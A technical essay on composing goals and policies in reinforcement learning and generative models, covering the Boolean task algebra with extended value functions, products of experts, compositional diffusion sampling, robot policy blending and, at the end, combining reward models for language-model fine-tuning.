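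Suppose each end state gives either a fixed high reward or a fixed low one. A task is then a set of desired end states. "Or" takes the union of two sets, "and" takes their intersection, and "not" takes the end states outside a set. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these tasks obey all the laws of Boolean algebra, the rules that "and", "or" and "not" follow in ordinary logic.

The maximum is the zero-temperature limit of a mixture, but the minimum has no such link to the product.

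Nangue Tasse and colleagues object to using the average reward to represent "and", because it rewards end states outside the intersection. Suppose that a desired end state gives a reward of 2, any other gives −0.1, and each step subtracts 0.1. An end state that satisfies only one of two goals then has an average reward of 0.95. If the end state that satisfies both is at least 11 steps further away, an agent that maximises the average goes to the nearer one. This is a mistake if we wanted both goals satisfied. But if satisfying one goal is worth about half as much to us as satisfying both, the average describes our preferences better than the minimum does.

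### Why ordinary value functions cannot give "and"

Nangue Tasse and colleagues test their method mainly in a grid divided into four rooms, with a goal in the centre of each and the rewards just described. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and a goal ends the task only if the agent chooses to stay there. It learns two base tasks. "Top" rewards it for ending in either top room, and "left" for ending in either left room, so "top and left" means ending in the top-left room.

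Suppose the agent is 10 steps from the top-right goal, 10 steps from the bottom-left goal and 20 steps from the top-left goal. Its value under "top" is 2 − 1 = 1, because it would go to the top-right goal. Its value under "left" is also 1, because it would go to the bottom-left goal. The true value of "top and left" is 2 − 2 = 0. If the top-left goal were two steps further away, the true value would fall to −0.2 but the values under "top" and "left" would stay the same, so no formula that uses only those two values can be right in both cases.

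An ordinary value function reflects only the best end state for its own task, which is usually the nearest desired one. If two tasks share an end state that isn't the nearest one for either, their value functions carry no information about it.

### Keeping a separate value for every end state

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' solution is the extended value function, Q(s, g, a), which also takes a target end state g as an input. The agent gets the task's usual reward if it ends the task at g, and a very large penalty if it ends anywhere else. The penalty must be at least the gap between the highest and lowest rewards multiplied by the number of steps between the two most distant states. With a gap of 2.1 and a distance of 20 steps, a penalty of 42 is enough to ensure the agent always goes to its target.

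The agent therefore learns how to reach every end state, including those its current task doesn't reward. To act, it picks the action with the highest value across all target end states. This is a form of generalised policy improvement, with one stored policy for each end state.

Composition is now easy to prove. The value of heading for g splits into two parts:

Q(s, g, a) = G(s, g, a) + r(g)

G is the total reward along the best route to g, not counting the reward at g itself. The tasks differ only at their end states, so G is the same for all of them. For "or", this gives

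max( G + r₁, G + r₂ ) = G + max( r₁, r₂ )

The left side is what the agent computes from its two old solutions, and the right side is the correct value for the composite task. The same argument works for the minimum. For "not", the agent adds the extended values for the best and worst tasks and subtracts the value for A, which leaves one G and the reflected reward. The proof holds even if the end states have more than two possible rewards, and only the full set of logical laws requires limiting them to two.

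By the same reasoning, averaging also becomes exact, since the average of G + r₁ and G + r₂ is G plus the average reward. In the corridor, averaging ordinary soft values gave the robot credit for leaving by both exits. Extended value functions avoid this by keeping the exits separate. Adding two extended value functions still fails, because the sum counts the route twice.

### "Top or left, but not both"

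An exclusive or requires one of two things but not both. For example, the exclusive or of "top" and "left" is "(top or left) and not (top and left)". In the four-room world, this goal is the top-right or the bottom-left room.

Suppose the agent is in the top-left room, at the distances shown in the table. The other columns give its extended values for each target, assuming it takes the best first action.

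| Target | Steps | Top | Left | Top or left | Top and left | One but not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Top right | 12 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Bottom left | 10 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | 17 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

For the top-left target, the best task has a value of 1.5 and the worst has −0.6. "Not (top and left)" is therefore 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.6. The minimum of this and the "or" value of 1.5 is −0.6. For the bottom-left target, the same steps give 1.0. This is the highest value in the last column, so the agent leaves its room and goes to the bottom-left one.

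The agent's ordinary values for "top" and "left" are both 1.5 here, and both come from the top-left room, which is the wrong place to go.

### How many tasks the agent has to learn

Nangue Tasse and colleagues choose the base tasks by numbering the end states in binary and using each digit as a task. Four end states need two digits, so two base tasks are enough. The four end states have 16 possible subsets, each defining a task, and the agent could solve all 16 tasks by combining "top" and "left". In one of them, "neither top nor left", the agent goes to the bottom-right room, which neither base task rewards.

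With K base tasks, an agent can form up to 2^(2^K) composite tasks, compared with 2^K − 1 if it can use only "or". For six base tasks, these limits are about 18 billion billion and 63.

The researchers also built a version of the world with 40 end states along the walls. They report that the agent needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 if it could combine tasks only with "or". The figure of 7 seems to be wrong. Their formula rounds log₂ of the number of end states down and adds one, which gives 6, and six binary digits are enough to label 64 end states. The formula also has a small error, because it gives 3 for the four-room world, where 2 are enough. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) rounds the logarithm up instead, which gives 2 for the four-room world and 6 for the larger one.

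But counting base tasks overstates the saving. An extended value function for 40 end states encodes how to reach all 40, so it takes more experience to learn than an ordinary value function. In the four-room world, the experience needed for both kinds grew in proportion to the number of tasks learned, but extended value functions needed more by a constant factor.

The method also worked with neural networks. In the video game that van Niekerk and colleagues used, an agent took images of the screen and the target as input and learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares. It could then collect objects that were blue or square, blue and square, or one but not both, without further training. But those two base tasks can't express every goal in the game, which has six kinds of object. For example, no combination of "blue" and "square" can separate a purple circle from a beige one.

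### Two value functions are enough

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that learning one extended value function is enough if actions are deterministic and end states have only two possible rewards, because each such function already contains a route to every end state.

The exclusive-or table shows this. The row for the top-left room contains only two values, 1.5 for tasks where that room is desired and −0.6 for tasks where it is not. Every other row also has at most two values. The agent therefore needs only two extended value functions, one for the task where every end state is desired and one for the task where none is. For any other task, it takes the values for the desired targets from the first function and the values for the remaining targets from the second.

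We then do the logic before using any value functions. To solve "top or left, but not both", we find the desired set, {top right, bottom left}, and look up the values for each target in it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit the basic observation to an earlier paper, *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022), but they work out its consequences. For 16 end states, they count six value functions in the original method, four for the base tasks and two for the best and worst tasks, which "not" requires. Their method uses only the last two.

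Without discounting, we could go further and use only one function, because the two differ by exactly the gap between the high and low rewards (2.1 in the table) for every end state the agent can reach. In effect, the agent has learned the cost of getting to each end state, so it can solve for any rewards at the end states, whether they come from a logical formula, an average or an arbitrary list. Todorov's agents had the same advantage after solving one goal for each end state.

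I therefore think the algebra is more useful for describing goals than for working out how to reach them. It is easier to say "blue but not square" than to list the objects that fit, but the agent did the work of solving the task earlier, when it learned the routes.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's experiments mostly support this view. In worlds with 4, 8 and 16 end states, both methods reached the best possible returns after enough training. With less training, the two-function method did better, even though the original method used more computation in total. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that taking maximums and minimums of half-trained value functions can mix good and bad estimates.

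In the Boxman video game, the two methods ended with similar returns. The original method needed fewer training steps per value function, but it had more functions to train, so the two-function method got close to its final performance with less training overall. These results, from three runs and five composite tasks, show no benefit from learning the extra base tasks, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

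### When actions have random results

The argument so far depends on the agent being able to choose exactly where it ends up. Van Niekerk and colleagues' example of the purple and blue states showed that this control matters for "or". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show how bad the problem can get when the agent lacks it.

They describe a world with n end states and one action for every non-empty set of them. Each action leads to a random member of its set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size, so actions with larger sets have smaller penalties. Reaching a desired end state gives a reward of 1, and reaching any other gives 0.

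With three end states, X, Y and Z, suppose the agent wants to reach X or Y.

| Action leads to | Chance of success | Cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X or Y | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| X or Z | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| X, Y or Z | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.61 |

For every goal, the best action is the one whose set matches the goal exactly. With n end states, there are 2^n − 1 non-empty goal sets, each with a different best action. For 16 end states, that is 65,535 goal sets.

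An agent using extended value functions would choose badly here. The action that leads to either X or Y incurs the large penalty half the time, whichever of the two is the target. The agent would therefore pick the action that leads only to X or the one that leads only to Y, and earn 0.5 instead of 0.875. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that no method can be optimal in every random world if it combines a small number of stored value functions by taking maximums or weighted averages.

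This is a worst case, and it needs as many actions as there are goal sets. An agent with five actions can't have 65,535 different best actions in one state, although its best policy as a whole could still differ for many of those goals.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the effect of randomness in a more ordinary setting, running all 16 tasks in the four-room world with a chance that the agent would slip and move in the wrong direction. They reported that the composed policies were "identical or very close to optimal". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof ran a similar test with 4, 8 and 16 end states and slip probabilities from 0 to 0.5, retraining the value functions each time. Both methods were close to optimal when slips were rare. As slips became more common, both fell below the best possible return, and the original method fell faster.

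The difference was largest for formulas with many "not"s. At a slip probability of 0.5 with 16 end states, the two-function method earned about 0.5 more reward per episode than the original method when 20–40% of the terms in a formula were negated, and about 1.3 more when 60–80% were. These differences are large, since reaching a goal gives a reward of only 2. They probably arise because "not" combines three learned value functions, along with their errors, while the maximum and minimum each return one of their inputs. In Boxman, where only one of the five tasks used "not", the two methods earned almost the same reward at every slip probability, and both were below the optimum.

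The 2020 claim therefore holds for small amounts of randomness but not in general. The slip tests in the room worlds are also fairly mild. A slip there wastes time but can't end the task in the wrong room, because the task ends only when the agent chooses to stay. In the three-state example, chance determines where the task ends.

### Avoiding places and doing things in order

"Not purple" in the original algebra means "don't finish at a purple object", so the agent can still walk through one on the way. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) gives the example of a truck that should avoid certain neighbourhoods, but only when it is carrying hazardous materials. In that case, we would like to combine "reach the depot" with "avoid those neighbourhoods".

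They propose two versions of safety. A minimum-violation agent passes through as few unwanted regions as possible and treats them all as equally bad. A prioritised-safety agent avoids the regions that the goal specifically rules out, even if that means taking a longer route or passing through other unwanted regions.

Both versions use a hierarchy of penalties. Each penalty is larger than the one below it by a factor greater than the number of steps in the longest route the agent might need. Suppose the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and the factor is 100. The penalty is then 10 for a step through an unwanted region and 1,000 for a step through a region that the goal rules out. A detour of up to 99 ordinary steps is therefore better than one step through an unwanted region.

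The minimum-violation version works with all three logical operations, but the prioritised version is harder to combine. Reflecting the rewards no longer negates a task correctly, so the agent has to learn each negated task separately. Combining two negated tasks can still fail, because the best route that avoids both regions may not be the best route for avoiding either one. The agent can end up moving back and forth forever. Averaging had the same weakness in the "tricky" test, where the best compromise was something that neither old policy would do.

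Leahy and colleagues demonstrated their method in grid worlds and in a physics simulation with continuous actions. They chose the best policies from four training runs and showed example routes, so their results show that the method can work but not how often. They found that the penalties made learning harder, so they had to introduce them only after the agent could reliably reach its goals.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) extends the algebra to tasks with several stages, such as "deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations". It expresses these tasks in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

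A program turns this instruction into a small diagram of stages, such as "needs coffee", "has coffee" and "finished". At each stage, the agent works out which stage to reach next and writes that as a logical goal. The first goal might be "at the coffee machine, and no decorations broken". The agent then achieves this goal by combining skills it has already learned.

To handle "never", the agent records in the end state whether it has broken a rule since the current stage began. Being at the coffee machine with the decorations intact is therefore a different end state from being there after breaking a decoration, and the original algebra can represent the difference.

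The researchers prove that the agent will always complete the task if actions are deterministic and every stage's goal can be reached from anywhere. It may not take the shortest route overall, because it plans each stage separately. For example, it might go to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on the way to the office.

In a simulated office, the agent learned 11 basic skills in 100,000 steps and then performed close to optimally on four tasks without further training. The hardest task was to deliver mail until there was none left, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol the rooms in order, all without breaking a decoration. Standard Q-learning failed to learn this task at all in 400,000 steps. In a video game, where the skills were learned with neural networks, the composed skills were also close to optimal on average but sometimes failed on tasks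 with difficult constraints because small errors in the skills added up.

### Which laws of logic products and mixtures break

The maximum gives the probability of meeting at least one of two goals, and the minimum gives the probability of meeting both, when the goals are maximally dependent but not when they are independent.

The table shows which laws each pair of operations obeys. "Not" is 1 − p in every column, and the mixture uses equal weights.

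| Law | Minimum and maximum | Product and "at least one" (independent) | Product and mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" means "A" | Yes | No | No |
| "A or A" means "A" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A or (A and B)" means "A" | Yes | No | No |
| "(A or B) or C" means "A or (B or C)" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A and (B or C)" means "(A and B) or (A and C)" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Not (A or B)" means "(not A) and (not B)" | Yes | Yes | No |
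| "A and not A" is impossible | Only if p is always 0 or 1 | Only if p is always 0 or 1 | Only if p is always 0 or 1 |

The first law is called idempotence, and breaking it can change the delivery robot's choice. When the robot multiplied the likelihoods for "fast and safe", it favoured corridor C, the compromise. If someone writes "fast and safe and safe", the product counts the safety likelihood twice. Corridors A, B and C then score 0.009, 0.081 and 0.064, so the robot chooses B. Repeating a goal does not change the result under the minimum.

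People often give goals that overlap without being identical, such as "be safe", "don't hit anyone" and "drive carefully". A product counts the shared part several times. Sometimes this is what we want. If two passengers both ask for a safe ride, safety may deserve more weight than if only one did. But the product is the same whether two people have the same wish or one person states it twice.

If every likelihood is 0 or 1, the product equals the minimum, and the chance of meeting at least one goal equals the maximum. The first two columns of the table then agree, and all the laws hold. Optimality likelihoods are exponentials, so they are never exactly 0, but they can get very close. With a reward gap of 2.1, an unwanted end state has a likelihood of 0.12 at a temperature of 1 and less than one in a billion at a temperature of 0.1.

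With intermediate rewards, the minimum and maximum still satisfy most of the Boolean laws. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the algebra to goals with such rewards. Nangue Tasse's thesis describes a robot arm that packs red and blue objects into a bin and gets more reward the closer it comes to packing all the objects of the right colour. "Not red" then means taking all the red objects out, because reflection rewards the robot for getting as far from the original goal as possible. If a half-full bin earns 0.5 for "red", it also earns 0.5 for "not red" and 0.5 for "red and not red", even though "red and not red" should be impossible to achieve.

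The minimum also ignores every likelihood except the lowest. It gives a corridor with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.9 the same score as one with 0.4 and 0.4, although the first is better for one goal and no worse for the other. The product scores the first corridor higher.

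## Products of experts in policies and generative models

The product of two likelihoods is a score, not a probability distribution. If we divide the scores of all the options by their total, they sum to 1, and an agent or a generative model can sample from them. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls the result a product of experts. Each "expert" is a separate probability model of the same data:

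p(x) = p₁(x) × p₂(x) × … × pₙ(x) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of the numerator over every possible x. Raising an expert to a power changes its influence.

To sample from a mixture, we pick one expert at random and draw x from it, so x only needs a high probability under that expert. In a product, a very low probability under any expert is enough to rule x out. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a unanimous vote.

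This veto lets experts specialise. In Hinton's example of handwritten digits, one expert models the rough shape of the digit and others constrain each small patch to look like part of a pen stroke. An expert can be wrong about everything outside its speciality, as long as the others rule out its mistakes. Hinton also fitted 15 experts to clusters of points on a grid with one cluster missing. The model represented each cluster as the overlap of two elongated bell curves, and it also generated points at the missing position.

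### A compromise that neither expert favours

Let the first expert be N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the second be N(4, 1). Multiplying them adds their exponents:

x²/2 + (x − 4)²/2 = (x − 2)² + 4

The constant 4 disappears when we normalise, which leaves N(2, ½).

| Density at | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Second expert | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
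| Even mixture | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The mixture keeps both peaks, while the product has a single peak at 2, where each expert's density is 14% of its maximum. The product is narrower than either expert, which a mixture can never be. Hinton argues that this matters when data have many dimensions. It takes about 35 numbers to describe a face, and a mixture of broad models can't specify all 35 precisely at once.

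If the experts are two independent measurements of one quantity, N(2, ½) is the right conclusion, because two measurements are more informative than one. It is less obviously right for goals. Suppose two passengers share a taxi, and one wants to get out at kilometre 0 and the other at kilometre 4. The product is highest at kilometre 2, so both would get out there. This is best if their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their destinations, but not if each of them only cares about being dropped exactly where they asked.

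Normalising also hides how badly the experts disagree. If we move the second expert's mean from 4 to 40, the product is N(20, ½), which is just as narrow, although both experts give values near 20 almost no probability. A veto is therefore relative. If every option has near-zero probability under some expert, the product still favours the least bad one. The disagreement shows up in Z, which is 0.28 if the two means are equal and 0.005 if they are 4 apart.

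Narrower experts have more influence on the product. If the second expert's variance is ¼ instead of 1, the product moves to N(3.2, 0.2). Weighted sums have the same scaling problem, because narrowing a bell curve is equivalent to scaling up its reward.

### The normalising constant

The normalizing constant Z is easy to calculate for bell curves and usually impossible otherwise. For black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, it is a sum over 2^4096 images. An agent that only compares options can ignore Z because it cancels, but training the experts together requires knowing how Z changes. Most of Hinton's paper is about a training method that avoids this calculation.

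Sampling from a product of experts is also hard. The simplest method is to have every expert generate an option independently and start again unless they all match. If ten experts each spread their probability evenly over ten options, and only one option is common to all of them, they would all match about once in 10 billion rounds. Practical methods instead start from a rough guess and improve it in small random steps.

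### Counting the reference policy once

We can multiply policies as well. Hunt and colleagues point out that averaging soft Q-functions produces a Boltzmann policy that is a product of the component policies. Over many steps, this product has the same errors as the averaged Q-functions, because the value functions of the component goals don't multiply.

Even for a single choice, a plain product can be wrong, because it counts the shared reference policy π₀ twice. The correct product is

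π(a|s) ∝ π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) / π₀(a|s)

Suppose a robot turns left 90% of the time by default and has two goals. Under each goal, turning right is three times as likely to be optimal as turning left.

| Policy | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% |
| Policy for either goal alone | 75% | 25% |
| π₁π₂ | 90% | 10% |
| π₁π₂/π₀ | 50% | 50% |

Both goals favour turning right, but the plain product equals the default policy because the second copy of π₀ cancels the effect of both goals.

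With exponents w₁ and w₂, the correct power of π₀ is 1 − w₁ − w₂. No correction is needed if the exponents sum to 1, as they do when we average Q-functions, or if the reference policy is uniform.

### Robot movements as products

Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, built policies for simulated characters from eight "primitives", which are simple policies for moving the body. Each primitive gives a bell curve for every action, such as the target angle of a joint. If primitive i has mean μᵢ, variance vᵢ and weight wᵢ, the product is another bell curve with

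mean = Σ (wᵢ/vᵢ) μᵢ / Σ (wᵢ/vᵢ) and variance = 1 / Σ (wᵢ/vᵢ)

Neither computing the normalizing constant Z nor sampling is difficult. A primitive can also have low variance for the left leg and high variance for the arms, so that other primitives control the arms.

A separate gating network sets the weights at every moment. Only this network receives the goal. The primitives receive only the state of the body, which stops any one of them from learning to do everything. The whole system first learns to imitate clips of walking and turning. The primitives are then frozen, and a new gating network is trained for each new task.

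The table shows average returns on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixture uses one primitive at a time, and the "latent" method replaces the primitives with a single network that turns a learned code into movements.

| Task and character | From scratch | Mixture | Latent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in a given direction, biped | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Carry a box, biped | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
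| Dribble a ball, biped | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dribble a ball, humanoid | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Dribble a ball, T-Rex | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.78 |

The product did much better than the mixture on the hard tasks, where the character has to do several things at once. The scores are averages over three training runs, but the largest gaps are far too big to be noise. The product was not always the best method. When a simulated ant practised running in three quarters of the possible directions and then had to run in the rest, the product scored 0.81, compared with 0.95 for training from scratch.

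These results are about combining skills, which is easier than combining goals. No primitive has a goal of its own, and the gating network learns by trial and error which weights work. If a product of primitives is a bad compromise, training can change the weights.

Qureshi, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had success with a weighted sum instead. In a maze with three targets, their simulated ant finished at 11% of its starting distance from the target, compared with 78% for a standard method. They write the combined policy as a mixture but describe the action as a weighted sum of the primitives' outputs, which is different. If we draw one number from N(0, 1) and one from N(4, 1) and average them, the result follows N(2, ½), the same distribution we get by multiplying the two densities and normalizing. Averaging actions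 can therefore blend skills in a way that a true mixture can't. Averaging and multiplying give different results when the variances are unequal, because only multiplying gives the more precise primitive more influence.

### Logical operations on images

Energy-based models were the first image generators that researchers combined in this way. To sample from a product, one starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that lowers the total energy, adding a little noise each time. These updates, called Langevin steps, don't require Z.

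Du and colleagues used this method to implement "and". When they specified only an object's position, 98% of images had the right position, and when they specified only its colour, nearly 100% had the right colour. With the product of the two models, 80% had the right position and 81% the right colour. With an earlier method, the figures were 15% and 34%. For faces, a product of "young", "female", "smiling" and "wavy hair" produced images statistically closer to real photographs than those from a network trained on all four attributes together.

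The operations can also be nested. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* gives the example of a horse on a sandy beach or a grass plain, on a day that isn't sunny:

p(x) ∝ p(x|horse) × ( ½ p(x|beach) + ½ p(x|grass) ) / p(x|sunny)^α

This formula combines a product, a mixture and a division, so it has the weaknesses of all three.

### Why adding the slopes misses the product

Most image generators are now diffusion models. For each noise level, these models learn the slope of the log-probability of data with that much noise added.

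Multiplying probabilities adds the slopes of their logarithms. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* used this as a shortcut, adding two models' slopes at every noise level. The shortcut is inexact because adding noise to a product of two distributions does not give the same distribution as multiplying their noisy versions.

For example, if we multiply N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) and then add noise of variance s, we get N(2, ½ + s). If we add the noise to each distribution before multiplying, we get N(2, (1 + s)/2). The two results agree only when s = 0. For s = 9, their variances are 9.5 and 5.

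The added slopes therefore pull samples towards 2 too strongly at every noise level above zero. If we start from very heavy noise and run the standard random sampler, the samples end up with a variance of ⅓ instead of ½. If we use a sampler that adds no randomness along the way, the samples collapse almost to a single point.

This is the same mistake as multiplying the desirabilities of two solved goals, because the probability of a noisy image is also an average over the clean images it could have come from.

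### Correcting the samples with Monte Carlo steps

The products of noisy distributions are still useful because they are simple bell curves at high noise and exactly the product we want at zero noise. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* uses them as intermediate targets. At each noise level, it takes several Langevin steps using the sum of the slopes, so that the samples settle into that level's product before moving to the next level. In the Gaussian example, the variance would follow (1 + s)/2 down to ½.

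Langevin steps of finite size introduce a small error. The usual remedy is to accept or reject each step according to how much it changes the probability. This correction requires the probability itself, so the researchers trained diffusion models that output an energy as well as its slope.

In a test with two-dimensional data, the average log-probability of the samples under the intended product rose from −6.5 with added slopes to 2.4 with Monte Carlo steps. Using more noise levels instead, with the same total computation, raised it only to −2.9. The researchers then generated images with objects at specified positions, correctly dividing out the shared prior. The table gives the share of images with every object in the right place.

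| Method | One object | Three objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added slopes | 71% | 66% | 57% |
| With Monte Carlo steps | 79% | 74% | 62% |
| Energy model, with accepted or rejected steps | 92% | 80% | 73% |

Nothing is combined in the first column, because the formula for one object is just the original model. Yet the gains there are about as large as those for five objects. The extra steps seem to improve samples in general, so the image test is weaker evidence that they fix composition specifically than the two-dimensional test is. The extra steps can also make sampling five times slower, and the energy models double the memory and computation.

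Langevin steps can take a long time to move between separate peaks. *Product of Experts for Visual Generation* (2025) reduces this problem by making each expert depend on the current outputs of the others, which leaves fewer separate peaks.

### Weighting and resampling

Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, runs many samples at once, gives each a weight, and periodically copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) describes a version that uses the summed slopes to propose samples and then corrects those samples.

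Skreta and colleagues derived the weights that make the samples follow the product at every noise level. For a plain product of two diffusion models, a sample's log-weight changes at a rate proportional to the inner product of the two slopes. It rises when both models push the sample in the same direction and falls when they push in opposite directions. In our example, the two experts push in opposite directions between 0 and 4 and in the same direction elsewhere. Samples outside that range therefore gain weight, which widens the distribution from a variance of ⅓ to the correct ½.

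They used this to design molecules that bind to two proteins at once, and tested it on 14 pairs of proteins. The table shows the average product of the two predicted binding scores, where higher is better.

| Target distribution | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the product | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Product | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Square of the product | 68.1 | 75.5 |

Resampling made almost no difference except for the squared product, where it made the molecules less varied. The standard deviations are also large, around 20 to 30. The best result came from a sharper distribution than the one that represents "and".

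Skreta and colleagues also applied their correction to guidance in a popular image generator. Guidance multiplies a power of the model's distribution with the prompt by a negative power of its distribution without the prompt. With the correction, a score for whether the image contained the requested objects and colours rose from 0.16 to 0.28 over eight prompts. However, the corrected method generated about 64 candidates for every distinct image, and the plain method might also have improved if it could choose from 64. At first, resampling left batches of nearly identical images because a few samples had almost all the weight, so the researchers had to shrink the weights and resample only during part of the process.

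In *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026) look for samplers whose weights behave better. They treat the movement of samples from one noise level to the next separately from the Langevin movement within a level. They divide the strength of the movement between levels by the sum of the experts' exponents, which halves it for a plain product of two experts.

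In the Gaussian example, halving is exactly right. The variance shrinks at the correct rate and every sample keeps the same weight, so there is no need to resample. More generally, if all the exponents are positive and mild conditions hold, the rule limits how fast any sample's weight can grow at a given moment. But the limit can become very loose near the end of sampling, and it doesn't guarantee the best samples.

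In the experiments, the rule clearly worked well for sharpening a single model and for samplers without randomness. But for products of three experts with random samplers, a strength between the recommended value and the original one often worked better. More Langevin movement improved the results in most tests, but it requires smaller steps, and so more of them.

Better sampling doesn't help if the product is the wrong target. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of one expert trained only on shapes and another only on colours. The shape expert's predictions about colour are arbitrary, but the product still includes them, and a single weight for each expert can't remove them without weakening its useful predictions about shape. The paper proposes choosing separate weights for different parts of the output. Peng and colleagues'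 primitives can do something similar through their variances, but only because the researchers trained them together.

### Generative flow networks and the harmonic mean

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule one piece at a time. It is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes* (Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine GFlowNets, and how to combine diffusion models, by adding invented labels, much as control as inference adds an optimality variable.

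They begin with an even mixture of two models, p₁ and p₂. Given an object x, the probability that it came from the first model is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Now suppose we draw two labels independently from these probabilities and "observe" that one label is 1 and the other is 2. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of x becomes

p(x) ∝ (p₁ + p₂) × p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × p₂/(p₁ + p₂) = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

This is the harmonic mean of the two models, up to a constant. It is high only where both are high, so it is another version of "and". If both labels are 1, the result is p₁²/(p₁ + p₂), which Garipov and colleagues call the contrast and which gives more weight to objects that are likely under the first model and unlikely under the second.

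The harmonic mean fixes one flaw of the product. If the two models are identical, it returns the same model, just as "A and A" means "A", whereas the product would sharpen it. Its value before normalising always lies between half the smaller probability and the smaller probability itself, so it behaves much like the minimum. It can still produce compromises, however. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), it has a single peak at 2 and is even narrower than the product.

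To sample from these combinations, Garipov and colleagues train a classifier to predict the labels from unfinished objects and use its predictions to adjust each step. A perfect classifier would give exact samples without extra Monte Carlo steps. But the classifier predicts the chance that the finished object will have the desired labels, which is the same kind of quantity as a desirability. In effect, the method learns the composite value function that the two original models didn't provide.

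### Combining robot diffusion policies

Many robots now use diffusion models to generate short sequences of actions. *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines two such policies by taking a weighted average of the slopes of their log-probabilities. The weights sum to 1, so a shared reference policy would count only once. The researchers try weights in steps of 0.1 and keep the one with the highest success rate. This search takes about 2.5 hours in one simulated benchmark.

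| Test | First policy | Second policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks, two policies of different types | 79% | 60% | 86% |
| Four simulated tasks, with a stronger first policy | 86% | 60% | 89% |
| Six two-armed simulated tasks, camera and 3D sensor | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Three real-robot tasks, camera and 3D sensor | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 34 of 60 |

The real-robot tasks were placing bottles, hanging a mug and cleaning a table. The improvements are encouraging for a method that needs no training, but some of them may come from selecting the best of several noisy results. In simulation, each success rate comes from 100 or 200 trials, so it can easily be off by several percentage points.

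In these tests, both policies have the same task. Cao and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that each policy estimates the same true slope with different errors, and a weighted average can cancel some of them. This is a good reason to combine two imperfect policies for one goal, but it doesn't apply to a robot with two different goals, because there is no single true slope to estimate.

They also tried an "and" that adjusts the weights at every step to keep the two policies' probabilities for the actions equal, and an "or" that samples from a mixture. In one simulated task, two policies that succeeded 2% and 3% of the time on their own reached 48% with "and" and 44% with "or". The similar success rates make sense if both policies have the same goal, since "A and A" and "A or A" should both mean "A". The large improvement is harder to explain, and the change in how the robot samples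 its actions may have mattered more than the logical operations.

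## Combining several reward models for language models

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. After training a model to imitate text, developers usually fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The rewards often come from reward models, networks that score responses for properties such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers tend to want several properties at once, so they usually use a weighted sum of the scores as the reward.

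Fine-tuning normally maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀, which is the model before fine-tuning. If we treat a whole response y to a prompt x as one action, the best model is a Boltzmann policy with temperature β:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

### Multiplying tuned models

Suppose we tune one model on reward r₁ and another on r₂, with the same π₀ and β. We then raise the two models to powers w₁ and w₂, which sum to 1 so that the reference model counts only once, and multiply them:

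π₁(y|x)^w₁ π₂(y|x)^w₂ ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / β )

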